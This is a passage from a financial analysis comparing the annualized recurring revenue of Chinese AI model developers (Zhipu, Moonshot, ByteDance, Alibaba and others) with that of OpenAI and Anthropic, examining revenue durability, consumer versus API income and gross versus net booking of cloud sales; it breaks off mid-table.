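The entry for ByteDance and Alibaba relies on Epoch AI's description of figures identical to Rhodium's. Both companies also take on custom projects. 张 reports that Alibaba's cloud business is training medical-imaging models with Tongji Hospital and that ByteDance's is developing a financial model with an investment company. Moonshot has started a programme for partners to deliver its models on site, according to *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026).

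ARR leaves out one-off work, which makes it a better forecast but a less complete measure of sales. The one-tenth ratio therefore excludes income that probably matters more to Chinese AI companies than to American ones. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* says overseas companies earn mainly from subscriptions and API payments, while Chinese ones depend more on project contracts and cloud platforms. An October essay on Huxiu, *国内大模型行业三类玩家格局初定，五条商业化路径与盈利三关显现* (2026), calls installation on customers' own servers the Chinese industry's largest source of revenue, though its leading example, iFlytek, is not among Rhodium's seven companies.

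### Zhipu's move from installations to API sales

Until recently Zhipu earned most of its money by installing models on the computers of government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. 张 mentions a project with a state investment group in Hangzhou, in which Zhipu built models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance. After the customer accepts such a project, Zhipu has to find a new project.

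Zhipu reports this work separately from its API platform. *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (财新, 2026) gives API revenue for the first half of 2026, and *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了* (魏, 2026) gives the API's share of revenue for all of 2025. The middle row of the table is the full-year 2025 figure minus the figure for the first half of that year.

| Period | API platform, million yuan | Installations, million yuan | API share of revenue |
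|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 29 | 162 | 15.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 161 | 372 | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | 825 | 129 | 86.5% |

Installation revenue more than doubled in one half-year and fell by almost two-thirds in the next, so a single month of it is a poor basis for a forecast. Some of the fall was deliberate. 魏 explains that Zhipu had planned to cut back on custom projects because they need a lot of staff and customers are slow to pay for them. Some customers also moved from their own installations to the API.

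Sources differ on what the $1.6 billion ARR for August covers. 财新 and 魏 present it as Zhipu's ARR without qualification, while 贾 (2026), in *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？*, attributes it to the "MaaS platform" (model-as-a-service), Zhipu's name for its API business. 贾 is probably right, because the roughly $250 million Zhipu disclosed for March covered only the API platform, according to China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR* (2026).

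The narrower basis also explains why Zhipu's January ARR was below its 2025 revenue. The API platform earned only about $28 million of that revenue, and a fast-growing business of that size could be expected to reach an ARR of $74 million.

By August, it hardly mattered whether Zhipu's ARR included installations. They brought in an average of $3.2 million a month in the first half of 2026, so including them would add about $38 million, or 2.4%, to an ARR of $1.6 billion. A large project completed in August could have added more. One-off contracts would account for a full percentage point of the one-tenth ratio only if the seven Chinese companies had together counted about $88 million of them in their measured months, 27 times Zhipu's monthly average.

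It matters more that Zhipu's API revenue is so recent. The platform earned about $123 million in the first half of the year. If its sales rose evenly from January's level to March's, it earned roughly $38 million in the first quarter and $85 million in the second. The second-quarter figure works out to $28 million a month, or about $340 million a year. Press reports put ARR at $1 billion in July, so monthly sales had roughly tripled from the second-quarter average. The timing fits the explanation by Bank of America's analysts, cited by 魏, that Zhipu's model GLM-5.2 came into wide use only from mid-June. Most of the $1.6 billion therefore reflects about ten weeks of customer spending after one successful release.

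### Income without a renewal date

A customer that has built a model into its software will probably keep using it, but can cut its spending to almost nothing without cancelling anything.

贾 reports that Zhipu recorded 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a point in time, mostly when customers used the service. According to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*, Zhipu spreads subscription fees over the subscription period, so subscriptions can make up at most the other 10.4%. 贾 therefore warns against treating Zhipu's ARR as revenue already secured for the coming year.

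Anthropic depends almost as heavily on pay-as-you-go use. Citing the company's share-sale filing, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

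A committed-spend contract is one of two arrangements that make usage income more secure. The customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a lower price per token. Anthropic has been moving large customers to these contracts, which they cannot cancel. However, the minimum may be far below current use. A customer that promises $60 million over three years and spends $5 million this month adds $60 million to ARR ($5 million times 12), but has guaranteed only $20 million a year.

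In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue for services it had not yet delivered. That equals about 17% of July's $65 billion ARR, or two months of revenue at July's pace. Some of it will arrive after the coming year, since the contracts can run for several years, and customers' use affects when Anthropic can record it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). More than four-fifths of the ARR was therefore not under contract.

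The other arrangement is prepaid credit, which becomes revenue only as customers use it. Zhipu held 302 million yuan (about $45 million) in such prepayments at the end of June, twice as much as six months earlier. At August's pace, customers would use that up in about ten days.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhipu, whose sales had grown enormously since June and whose customers had probably paid more in advance by then. The $45 million would have covered about seven weeks of Zhipu's estimated second-quarter revenue, and Anthropic's $10.8 billion about twelve weeks of its own, so neither company had secured more than a few months of revenue. Anthropic's measure is also broader, because it includes payments that customers have promised but not yet made.

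### Three conditions for trusting ARR

钛媒体 names three conditions under which ARR is a fair basis for valuing a company: customers keep renewing, switching suppliers is costly, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Sellers of office software often meet all three, but API businesses have trouble with each.

Renewal is the hardest to judge because the businesses are young. The usual measure is net revenue retention, which divides what last year's customers pay now by what they paid then. A result above 100% means increases in spending outweighed cuts and departures. PitchBook (2026), a private-company data provider, estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140% to 170% before the company's accounts became public. It said it would need to revise the estimate substantially if retention excluding Google and Amazon turned out to be below 120%.

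Even a retention rate of 170% would give investors little information about most of Anthropic's revenue. The company earned about twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If its customers from 2025 had increased their spending by 70%, they would account for only 14% of the new total, and the other 86% would come from customers who had joined within the past year. More likely, PitchBook's estimate was much too low and the older customers increased their spending several times over. Either way, few customers have paid anything close to their current bills for a full year. The reported results for Zhipu and MiniMax include growth in use and revenue but no retention rate.

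Switching can be very easy for API customers, who can hold accounts with several suppliers and send each task to whichever they prefer. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through one connection, Zhipu's share of the use of its own model GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 88% in late August to 22% twenty days later. Zhipu had published the model's weights, and 26 other companies were offering it by then, eight of them at a lower price, so customers could switch suppliers without changing models. According to 张, Zhipu's own daily volume fell by 70% while total use of the model rose by 17%.

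OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its data probably overstate how fast a typical company would switch. Data from ordinary businesses show that many use several suppliers, with few signs that they are leaving any of them. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses spending data from American companies that manage their payments through Ramp. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms serving many models, which Ramp treats as an imperfect proxy for the use of open and Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports a rise to 6.1% in July.

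Of the businesses on those platforms, 85.8% also paid OpenAI, 93.2% paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid at least one of them, so 82.6% paid both and already had working accounts with three suppliers. Median spending among businesses on the platforms was $248 per employee in June, 23 times that of the median business paying for AI, so their choices affect far more revenue than their number suggests. But Ramp's economists found no sign that these businesses were replacing the American companies, and the businesses' median spending on AI had risen by 21% since May.

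Some companies have moved work to Chinese models. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending by steering employees to Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM models, its chief executive wrote in June. Fortune reports that Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi. A software company like Cursor can move all its users' work to another model with a single decision. Moonshot and Zhipu gained these customers because switching is easy, so they could also lose them.

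No company that sells tokens meets the condition about cost, because each request takes computing power. Zhipu spent about 75 cents of each dollar of API sales on delivering the service in the first half, for a gross margin of 24.6%. Thin margins limit what a supplier can do to keep its customers. If costs stayed the same, a 25% price cut would leave Zhipu selling slightly below cost. 凤凰网 gives Rhodium's estimates of company-wide gross margins as about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek and 18% for MiniMax, so Anthropic could match a much larger discount. However, Zhipu's computing cost per token fell by about 80% between January and the summer, according to 李.

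### A few large customers

Anthropic's revenue is concentrated among large customers, so losing one of them would do more harm than if revenue were spread evenly across millions. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra. They spent an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

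An average of $2.2 million can hide some very large accounts, though it doesn't suggest dangerous dependence on any one buyer. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that an AI consultant told the news site Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand and the client is unnamed. If the story is true, that month's spending would have added about $6 billion to ARR, more than half the combined figure for all seven Chinese companies, even though the client presumably didn't repeat it.

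Zhipu's ARR may now depend considerably more on its ten largest customers than it did in January. Between January and August, those customers' daily use rose 98-fold, while use across the whole platform rose a little over 40-fold. If the top ten were the same companies in both months, their share of all tokens grew about 2.4 times. Zhipu has not disclosed that share, and their share of revenue may be smaller than their share of tokens because large buyers often get discounts.

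### So far, use has grown

The best defence of ARR is that revenue has kept rising even though customers have been free to leave all along. Individual customers can leave, and the next twelve months' revenue will still match ARR if total spending stays at the measured month's level.

Past figures have easily passed that test, and anyone who discounted them because customers had no contracts would have greatly underestimated later revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and it earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Zhipu's API platform had an ARR of $74 million in January and earned $123 million by the end of June. Zhipu also roughly doubled its average API price while use was growing.

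The record is short, though, and covers only a period in which the whole market was growing. New customers arriving this fast can hide the loss of many old ones. 王净宇, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom 李 interviewed, argues that Zhipu's growth after its price rises does not yet prove that it can hold those prices. The real test will be whether customers keep paying once competition is stronger and computing power more plentiful.

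ARR matches the next year's revenue only if monthly revenue holds steady. If monthly revenue shrank by 5% a month, revenue over the next year would be 73% of ARR. If it grew by 4% a month, as Anthropic's did in August and September, it would be 130%. API customers can cause either result by changing how much they use.

### Which side is more exposed

The Chinese total is probably less secure than the US total, mainly because of the independent model developers. Customers can get many of their models from other hosts, and Zhipu and MiniMax have low margins, which leave them little room to defend their sales with discounts. Much of their revenue is also very new. Zhipu's sales multiplied over one summer, and MiniMax's $800 million figure is based on a single week. Anthropic also has usage contracts and relies heavily on large customers, but it has higher margins, several billion dollars of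 committed spending, and accounts that confirm its summer run rate through September.

The uncertainty is greatest for ByteDance and Alibaba, which together account for 60% of the Chinese total. Neither company's revenue figure comes with data on retention or large customers. Both companies sell models alongside other cloud services, so their customers may be slower to leave than Zhipu's.

If Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek lost half of their combined $3.9 billion of ARR and nothing else changed, the Chinese total would fall to $8.75 billion, and the ratio of Chinese to US ARR would fall from 10.2% to 8.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to lose 18% of their ARR, about $19 billion, to bring the ratio back to 10.2%.

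## Consumer subscriptions, API sales and income inside larger companies

Rhodium's ARR totals combine consumer subscriptions and API sales, in proportions that differ greatly between China and the United States. More than half of the Chinese total comes from ByteDance and Alibaba, which earn most of their revenue from advertising and online shopping. The ratio between the Chinese and US totals therefore depends on which sales these two companies count as AI.

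### How different payments enter one month

Suppose three customers use the same AI model. Ana pays $20 a month for a subscription. Ben paid $240 in January for the whole year. Chen runs a small website that used $20 worth of tokens through the API in August. The company records $20 of August revenue from each of them, which for Ben is a twelfth of his prepayment, so each adds $240 to ARR.

Ana's $240 is safer than Chen's because her payments continue until she cancels, and many subscribers put off cancelling. Ben has already paid, but at the end of August only four months of his plan remain, so his payment covers only $80 of the $240 the company expects from him over the next year.

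If a company annualizes the cash it receives instead of the revenue it records, Ben adds $2,880 to ARR in January and nothing in any other month. A discount on annual plans could then inflate ARR for the month of the sale.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 70% of OpenAI's ARR, then around $13 billion, came from consumers paying for ChatGPT. The standard plan cost $20 a month, so every ten million subscribers added $2.4 billion to ARR. If consumer subscriptions had the same share in August 2026, they accounted for $28 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the share may have changed a good deal while revenue tripled.

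Usage-based sales to businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions and everything else made up about 20%. At July's $65 billion, that 20% would be roughly $12.7 billion, more than the ARR of all seven Chinese companies together.

Some of Anthropic's API income comes from subscriptions to other companies' products. Programmers typically pay a monthly fee for coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and according to 虎嗅网, these two account for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. That share is hard to believe for the summer of 2026, when it would mean about $16 billion a year from two customers. The figure probably dates from when Anthropic was much smaller.

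### Who pays the Chinese model developers

The table takes API shares from Huxiu's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), an essay about ByteDance's AI income, and overseas shares from 虎嗅网. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Company | Rhodium's ARR, $ billion | Share from API sales | Share from outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 1.6 | all, including coding subscriptions (July 2026) | — |
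| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | over 70% (June 2026) | over half since late 2025 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | — | 61% of revenue, first half of 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | about 90% (July 2026) | — |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | 0.4 | — | 75% of ARR, to March 2026 |

DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so nearly all its income comes from developers. A July report by the news site The Information, which is also the source for DeepSeek's API share, put annualised revenue at $400 million to $500 million. China AI Dispatch's *The Convert* gives the same range. Rhodium's $0.5 billion is at the top of that range, which supports dating the figure to early summer. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and began charging more at peak hours, which would help explain why other estimates reached $1 billion by late September.

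Huxiu's 70% figure for the API share dates from when Moonshot's ARR was only about $300 million. The company had stopped accepting new consumer subscribers because it was short of computing power. Unless it reopened subscriptions soon afterwards, most of its growth to $1 billion must have come through the API, and the API share is now higher.

MiniMax sells companion apps such as Talkie to consumers and model access to developers. Its overseas share has fallen. *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026) put it at over 70% around the time of the company's January listing. Morgan Stanley said a $20 billion valuation for Kling would be about 20 times its 2026 ARR, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). This implies the bank expected ARR of about $1 billion, more than double Kling's share of Rhodium's total.

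If the overseas shares apply to the ARR figures, Moonshot, MiniMax and Kling earn at least $1.3 billion of their combined $2.2 billion outside China. That is 12% of the Chinese total, before counting any foreign customers of the other four companies. The one-tenth ratio compares companies by where they are based, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese customers spend on AI relative to American customers.

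### Free chatbots

Chinese consumers can use most of the leading chatbots for free. Baidu started charging for its Ernie chatbot in November 2023 and made it free again in April 2025, after DeepSeek released a free competitor. Zhao explains that companies such as Baidu and ByteDance use chatbots to attract people, then earn money from API sales, cloud services and advertising. Subscriptions are harder to sell in China because incomes are lower and people are not used to paying for software. In 2024, spending on software was about $84 per employed person in China and $2,284 in the United States. These figures include business software, so they reflect the whole market more than individuals' willingness to pay.

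ByteDance's Doubao had 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 and earned less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost cited by Huxiu. Most of that was commission on purchases in the app's shop. Computing for Doubao cost tens of millions of yuan a day. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, has up to 800 million daily users and earns an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertising, at least 250 times as much per user as Doubao.

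ByteDance can afford to run Doubao at a loss. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. A year of AI sales at July's pace would equal about five weeks of that profit.

Rhodium's ARR comparison does not list Tencent, though Tencent may earn as much from AI as some of the companies it does list. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the company credits AI with making advertisements in its WeChat app more effective and raising their price. Revenue was about 7.9 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, or $4.7 billion annualized. If AI produced half of that increase, it added about as much annual revenue as Alibaba's entire ARR in the comparison.

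Outsiders cannot tell whether half is the right share, and Tencent may not be able to either, because that would require estimating what advertisers would have paid without AI. ARR leaves out advertising income due to AI because no customer is billed for the AI itself. This affects the figures for both countries, since Google and Meta also use AI to choose and place advertisements. Including this income for Tencent alone would make the comparison worse.

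To test whether consumers will pay, ByteDance introduced Doubao subscriptions on 24 June at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month and kept a free version. Outside analysts estimated that Doubao lost about 6.1 million users, or 1.8%, as a result, mostly light users.

Potential consumer revenue is large compared with today's ARR. Tencent's research institute estimates that 9.8% of Chinese consumers who use AI pay for it. If the same share of Doubao's 382 million monthly users paid for the cheapest plan, ByteDance would earn about $4.6 billion a year, and the one-tenth ratio would rise to about 14.5%. That assumption is optimistic because Doubao's users are used to paying nothing. Morgan Stanley forecasts $44 billion for all Chinese consumer AI in 2030, according to 凤凰网, which is only slightly more than OpenAI's ARR in August 2026.

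### Where ByteDance's $4 billion comes from

The $4 billion figure became public on 30 July, when ByteDance merged the product team of Lark, its workplace app, with the Doubao team. *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on a South China Morning Post article whose reporters had seen an internal memo about the merger. *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (Caixin, 2026) and *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) both attribute the $4 billion to the company's "large-model business". Rhodium's July figure for ByteDance is almost certainly the same number, which seems to have come from inside ByteDance.

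Yang (2026), in *字节跳动 To B战略升级*, adds that the calculation used average consumption in July, which suggests metered use more than subscriptions. The total comes to about 73 million yuan a day, so the Doubao app's reported income of under 1 million yuan would be less than 1.4% of it.

Video generation is the largest known part. LatePost reported that Seedance, ByteDance's video model, earned more than 1 billion yuan a month, or about $1.8 billion a year, which is 45% of the $4 billion. Most of the rest probably comes from businesses that buy access to language models from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company. KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models not lower prices* reports that the company processes 180 trillion tokens a day and that more than 200 clients have each used over a trillion tokens in total.

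Huxiu estimates from such clues that consumers supply less than a tenth of the $4 billion. This is an outsider's estimate, but a simple calculation supports it. To reach a tenth in July, Doubao would have needed about 3.3 million subscribers to its cheapest plan, nearly 1% of its monthly users, within five weeks of the plan's launch.

Volcano Engine's own target fits the $4 billion less well. The company reportedly raised its target for 2026 model sales from 10 billion yuan to 15 billion. At July's pace, ByteDance's large-model business would earn about 13.4 billion yuan from July to December. That would leave only 1.6 billion yuan for the first six months, about as much as Volcano Engine's model sales for all of 2025, and any growth after July would leave even less. Either the target was already too low by the summer or the $4 billion includes income from outside Volcano Engine's model sales,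 such as AI features in Lark.

Use by ByteDance's own apps is another uncertainty. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, has said that the 180 trillion tokens include internal use and the Doubao app. Huxiu calculates that a year of that use would be worth 33 billion to 66 billion yuan at the lowest prices outside customers pay, whereas $4 billion is 27 billion yuan. Much of the use must therefore be free or priced below the public rates. Press accounts do not describe how the $4 billion was calculated in enough detail to rule out that ByteDance's "consumption" includes charges between its divisions, in which case part of the total would be money the group pays itself.

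### What Alibaba counts as AI

EconoTimes wrote in November, without giving a source, that the figures for Alibaba and ByteDance "also covered cloud computing and other related businesses". If so, the Chinese total is much too high. The claim also conflicts with the narrower description of Epoch AI's identical figures.

Alibaba's accounts show that the claim can't be right for ordinary cloud computing. *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), the company's results for April to June, gives revenue for its new AI Cloud and Compute Services division. Xinhua's *Alibaba Q1 revenue rises 9 pct in FY2027* (2026) gives the narrower figure for AI-related products, and 虎嗅网 gives revenue for the division containing the model laboratories and the Qwen apps. The last column multiplies each quarterly figure by four and converts it at Rhodium's exchange rate.

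| Alibaba measure | April–June 2026, billion yuan | Yearly pace, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| AI-related products | 12.4 | 7.4 |
| AI Labs and Applications | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| ARR in Rhodium's comparison (August) | | 2.4 |

Rhodium's figure is about a twelfth of the cloud division's revenue and a third of AI-related product revenue. China AI Map describes AI-related product revenue as a platform measure, which includes model training and other AI services sold through the cloud, and warns against treating it as revenue from Qwen alone.

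The $2.4 billion most likely comes from a measure that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, introduced on an earnings call in May. Wu said that ARR from AI models and applications had passed 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, and set a target of 30 billion yuan for the end of the year. Rhodium's August figure equals about 16 billion yuan, twice the May figure. From that level, ARR would need to grow about 17% a month to reach the target, slower than the roughly 26% a month implied between May and August.

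Huxiu describes the 8 billion yuan more broadly, as all of Alibaba Cloud's AI income, including computing power and projects for government customers. An ARR of 8 billion can't cover all of that, because the accounts show that AI-related products brought in 9.0 billion yuan between January and March alone, a yearly pace of 36 billion. The quarterly revenue and the ARR are easy to confuse because the numbers are close. Similar confusion may also explain the EconoTimes claim, or EconoTimes may have meant only that both companies sell their models through their cloud businesses, which is true.

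A broader definition would change the ratio more than any error in an individual company's figure. Replacing the $2.4 billion with revenue from all AI-related products would raise the Chinese total to $15.7 billion and the ratio to 15%. Counting the entire cloud division would raise the ratio to 35%. But the American total leaves out the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so neither result would be a fair comparison.

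### A wider gap in subscriptions than in API sales

These splits can be used to divide the one-tenth ratio roughly into separate consumer and business ratios. The calculation uses OpenAI's 70% consumer share from 2025 and Anthropic's 80% business share from the first half of 2026. It counts as consumer income a tenth of ByteDance's and DeepSeek's ARR, three-tenths of Moonshot's, and all of MiniMax's and Kling's. It counts all of Zhipu's and Alibaba's ARR as business income.

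| Kind of income | Chinese companies, $ billion | US companies, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and other consumer income | 1.95 | 40.7 | 4.8% |
| API and other business sales | 8.75 | 64.3 | 13.6% |
| **Total** | **10.7** | **105** | **10.2%** |

The Chinese companies earn about a seventh as much as the American ones from business sales and about a twentieth as much from consumers. The Chinese consumer figure is probably too high, because MiniMax and Kling also sell to businesses. The American consumer figure is also too high if some of Anthropic's subscribers are companies paying for their staff.

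The consumer share of OpenAI's revenue is the weakest input because it is from 2025. If consumers now supplied only half of that revenue, the ratios would be 6.0% for consumer income and 12.1% for business sales, a smaller but still clear gap. Free chatbots therefore explain part of China's low total, but even without consumer income on either side, the American total would be seven or eight times as large.

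### Companies missing from both sides

Without ByteDance and Alibaba, the Chinese total falls to $4.3 billion and the ratio to 4.1%. Also excluding Kling, which belongs to Kuaishou, reduces them to $3.9 billion and 3.7%. This is a better comparison of independent model developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not divisions of larger groups either. Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek together earn about as much as ByteDance does from its models.

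China's largest seller of AI models is part of ByteDance, a social media company, while the two largest sellers in the American total are independent. Excluding ByteDance for that reason would remove 37% of Chinese model revenue and nothing from the American total, which would make the comparison of the two countries' AI industries worse.

Adding the missing American companies would lower the ratio. Google is the most important, because it develops its own leading models and sells them to both consumers and businesses. If G is Google's ARR from models in billions of dollars, the ratio becomes

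10.7 / (105 + G)

The ratio is 9.3% if Google's figure is $10 billion and 7.9% if it is $30 billion. Google's figure would have to be $105 billion, as much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, to halve the ratio calculated without Google.

Choosing G raises the same problem as choosing a figure for Alibaba. Gemini subscriptions and API charges clearly belong in it, but Google also rents computing power to other AI companies and shows AI-written answers next to search advertisements, so a wide enough definition could include much of the company's revenue. Rhodium's narrow figure for Alibaba would be comparable only with a Google figure that was also limited to sales of models and applications. If Google were added, Tencent and Baidu should be too, and together they would have to contribute about $1 billion for every $10 billion from Google to keep the ratio at 10.2%.

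The comparison also omits Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Microsoft sells its own Copilot subscriptions but also resells OpenAI's models, so adding its AI revenue could count some sales twice. Most of Meta's gains from AI, like Tencent's, are probably inside its advertising revenue. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, would be the simplest to add because it sells subscriptions and API access to its Grok models much as OpenAI does.

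### The 2025 count of AI apps

The ranking that Unique Research and Tech Buzz China published in November 2025 shows how much the choice of companies matters. Its four Chinese developers had 1.23% of the total ARR. The Star reported that the plant-identification app PictureThis had helped Glority, the highest-ranked of the four, reach 20th place with an estimated $173 million in ARR. The others were ByteDance, the education company Zuoyebang and Plaud, which makes a note-taking app. Only ByteDance is also in Rhodium's comparison.

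OpenAI and Anthropic led the list with about $17 billion and $7 billion. Rhodium's comparison uses only these two companies as the denominator, and on that basis the four Chinese developers' $447 million comes to 1.9%. Changing the denominator therefore explains little of the difference between 1.23% and 10.2%. The exclusion of publicly listed groups explains much more, and so does the focus on apps, since most Chinese model revenue comes from the API. Rapid growth in API sales during 2026 also explains some of the difference.

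Unique Research's method may have missed some Chinese income even among apps. Delta Wu, who heads the firm, said that the estimates came from its own modelling, which included tracking how many visitors each product's website sent to payment services such as Stripe. This tracking should work well for subscriptions sold on the web to foreign customers, but it would be less likely to detect payments inside Chinese apps or invoices to business customers. Anthropic's $7 billion almost certainly included API sales, so the ranking did not apply a strict definition of app income to every company.

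The ranking relates more closely to the consumer ratio of 4.8% than to the one-tenth figure, and it also suggests that Chinese companies earned little from subscriptions at home. Of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI apps that the researchers identified, 19 made most of their money abroad. Some companies had moved abroad, including the video company HeyGen and the AI agent company Manus. The researchers counted Plaud as Chinese even though it was registered in the United States, so the Chinese share also depended on how they assigned companies to countries.

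## Sales through clouds and open weights: who records the revenue

Many customers buy access to an AI developer's models from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which collects the money and passes some of it to the developer. The developer can record either the customer's full payment or only the part it receives. Anthropic and OpenAI record these sales differently, so the $105 billion total combines figures calculated in two ways. Chinese developers also publish many of their models as open weights, which lets other companies sell access to them and keep the revenue.

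### One $100 sale in two sets of books

Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for using a model, and the provider keeps $30. Under *gross booking*, the developer records revenue of $100 and treats the provider's $30 as a cost. Under *net booking*, it records only the $70 it receives. The provider should record revenue of $30 in the first case and $100 in the second.

| | Developer books gross | Developer books net |
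|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Developer's cost for the cloud's cut | $30 | none |
| **Developer keeps** | **$70** | **$70** |
| Cloud's revenue | $30 | $100 |
| Cloud's cost for paying the developer | none | $70 |
| **Cloud keeps** | **$30** | **$30** |

The developer receives $70 either way, though it may still have to pay for the computing. If the sale recurs every month, it adds $1,200 to ARR when booked gross and $840 when booked net.

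The "principal" in a sale books the full price, and an agent books only its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed for Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says a company's role depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

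Anthropic regards itself as the principal when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells Claude, because it sets the price and provides the service. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that OpenAI had told investors and staff this treatment inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. For its own models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal and records only its 20% share, according to the technology site The Decoder. On a $100 sale, OpenAI would record $20 and Anthropic would record $100.

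OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, separate from the 20% it received from Azure sales. OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting this payment, so a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 adds $20 to its revenue and $4 to its costs. If the rate still applied to all of OpenAI's revenue in August, the payment came to $8 billion a year on a run rate of $40 billion. Subtracting it from OpenAI's ARR would be a mistake because it is an expense, like electricity.

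### What net booking would take off Anthropic's figure

The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts the share at 48% of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

The S-1 also shows roughly what Anthropic paid for this. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes the company's statement that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025. The headline gives the increase as the total, but the two are close because Anthropic spent only $120 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2025. The fees in the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion.

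| | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Sales through clouds | $2.16 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Fees to partners | $0.35 billion | $2.7–2.8 billion |
| Fees as a share of cloud sales | 16% | about 35% |
| Fees as a share of all revenue | 7.6% | about 17% |

The columns do not match exactly. The 2025 figures cover only Amazon and Google, while the 2026 sales include Microsoft. The 2026 fees also cover all of Anthropic's channel partners, which include the three clouds, as 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) notes.

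In early September, before the filing, a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would reduce its revenue by only 6–10%. The 2025 result is within that range but the 2026 result is far outside it, so the source may have been relying on older accounts. The filing is better evidence for the summer of 2026.

It is less clear why the fees rose from 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales to about 35. Some of the fees may have gone to consultancies and other resellers. If the cloud providers still took 16 cents per dollar, they received about $1.3 billion of the fees, and other partners received at least $1.4 billion.

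A change in Anthropic's computing costs is another possible explanation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* cites a report in The Information that Amazon received about half of the gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the models) on Anthropic's sales through Amazon. Under such an agreement, the cloud provider receives more per dollar of sales when the models cost less to run. If running them cost $68 for every $100 of sales, the gross profit would be $32 and Amazon would receive $16. If the cost fell to $35, Amazon would receive $32.50.

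The second case uses the 65% gross margin that Rhodium estimated for Anthropic as a whole, and its result is close to the 35% in the table. The explanation therefore fits both periods, though it assumes that Google and Microsoft have terms similar to Amazon's.

### The $105 billion on each basis

The available estimate for OpenAI is from April 2026. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that gross booking would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, according to a person familiar with the numbers. If OpenAI was recording 20 cents of each dollar, that $8 billion was the other 80 cents, and customers were buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft at a rate of about $10 billion a year, of which OpenAI recorded $2 billion.

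OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion that spring and $40 billion in August. If sales through Microsoft grew at the same rate, the addition would have been $12.8 billion by August. The table uses both amounts and leaves the Chinese total at $10.7 billion.

| Basis | OpenAI, $ billion | Anthropic, $ billion | Total, $ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 40 | 65 | 105 | 10.2% |
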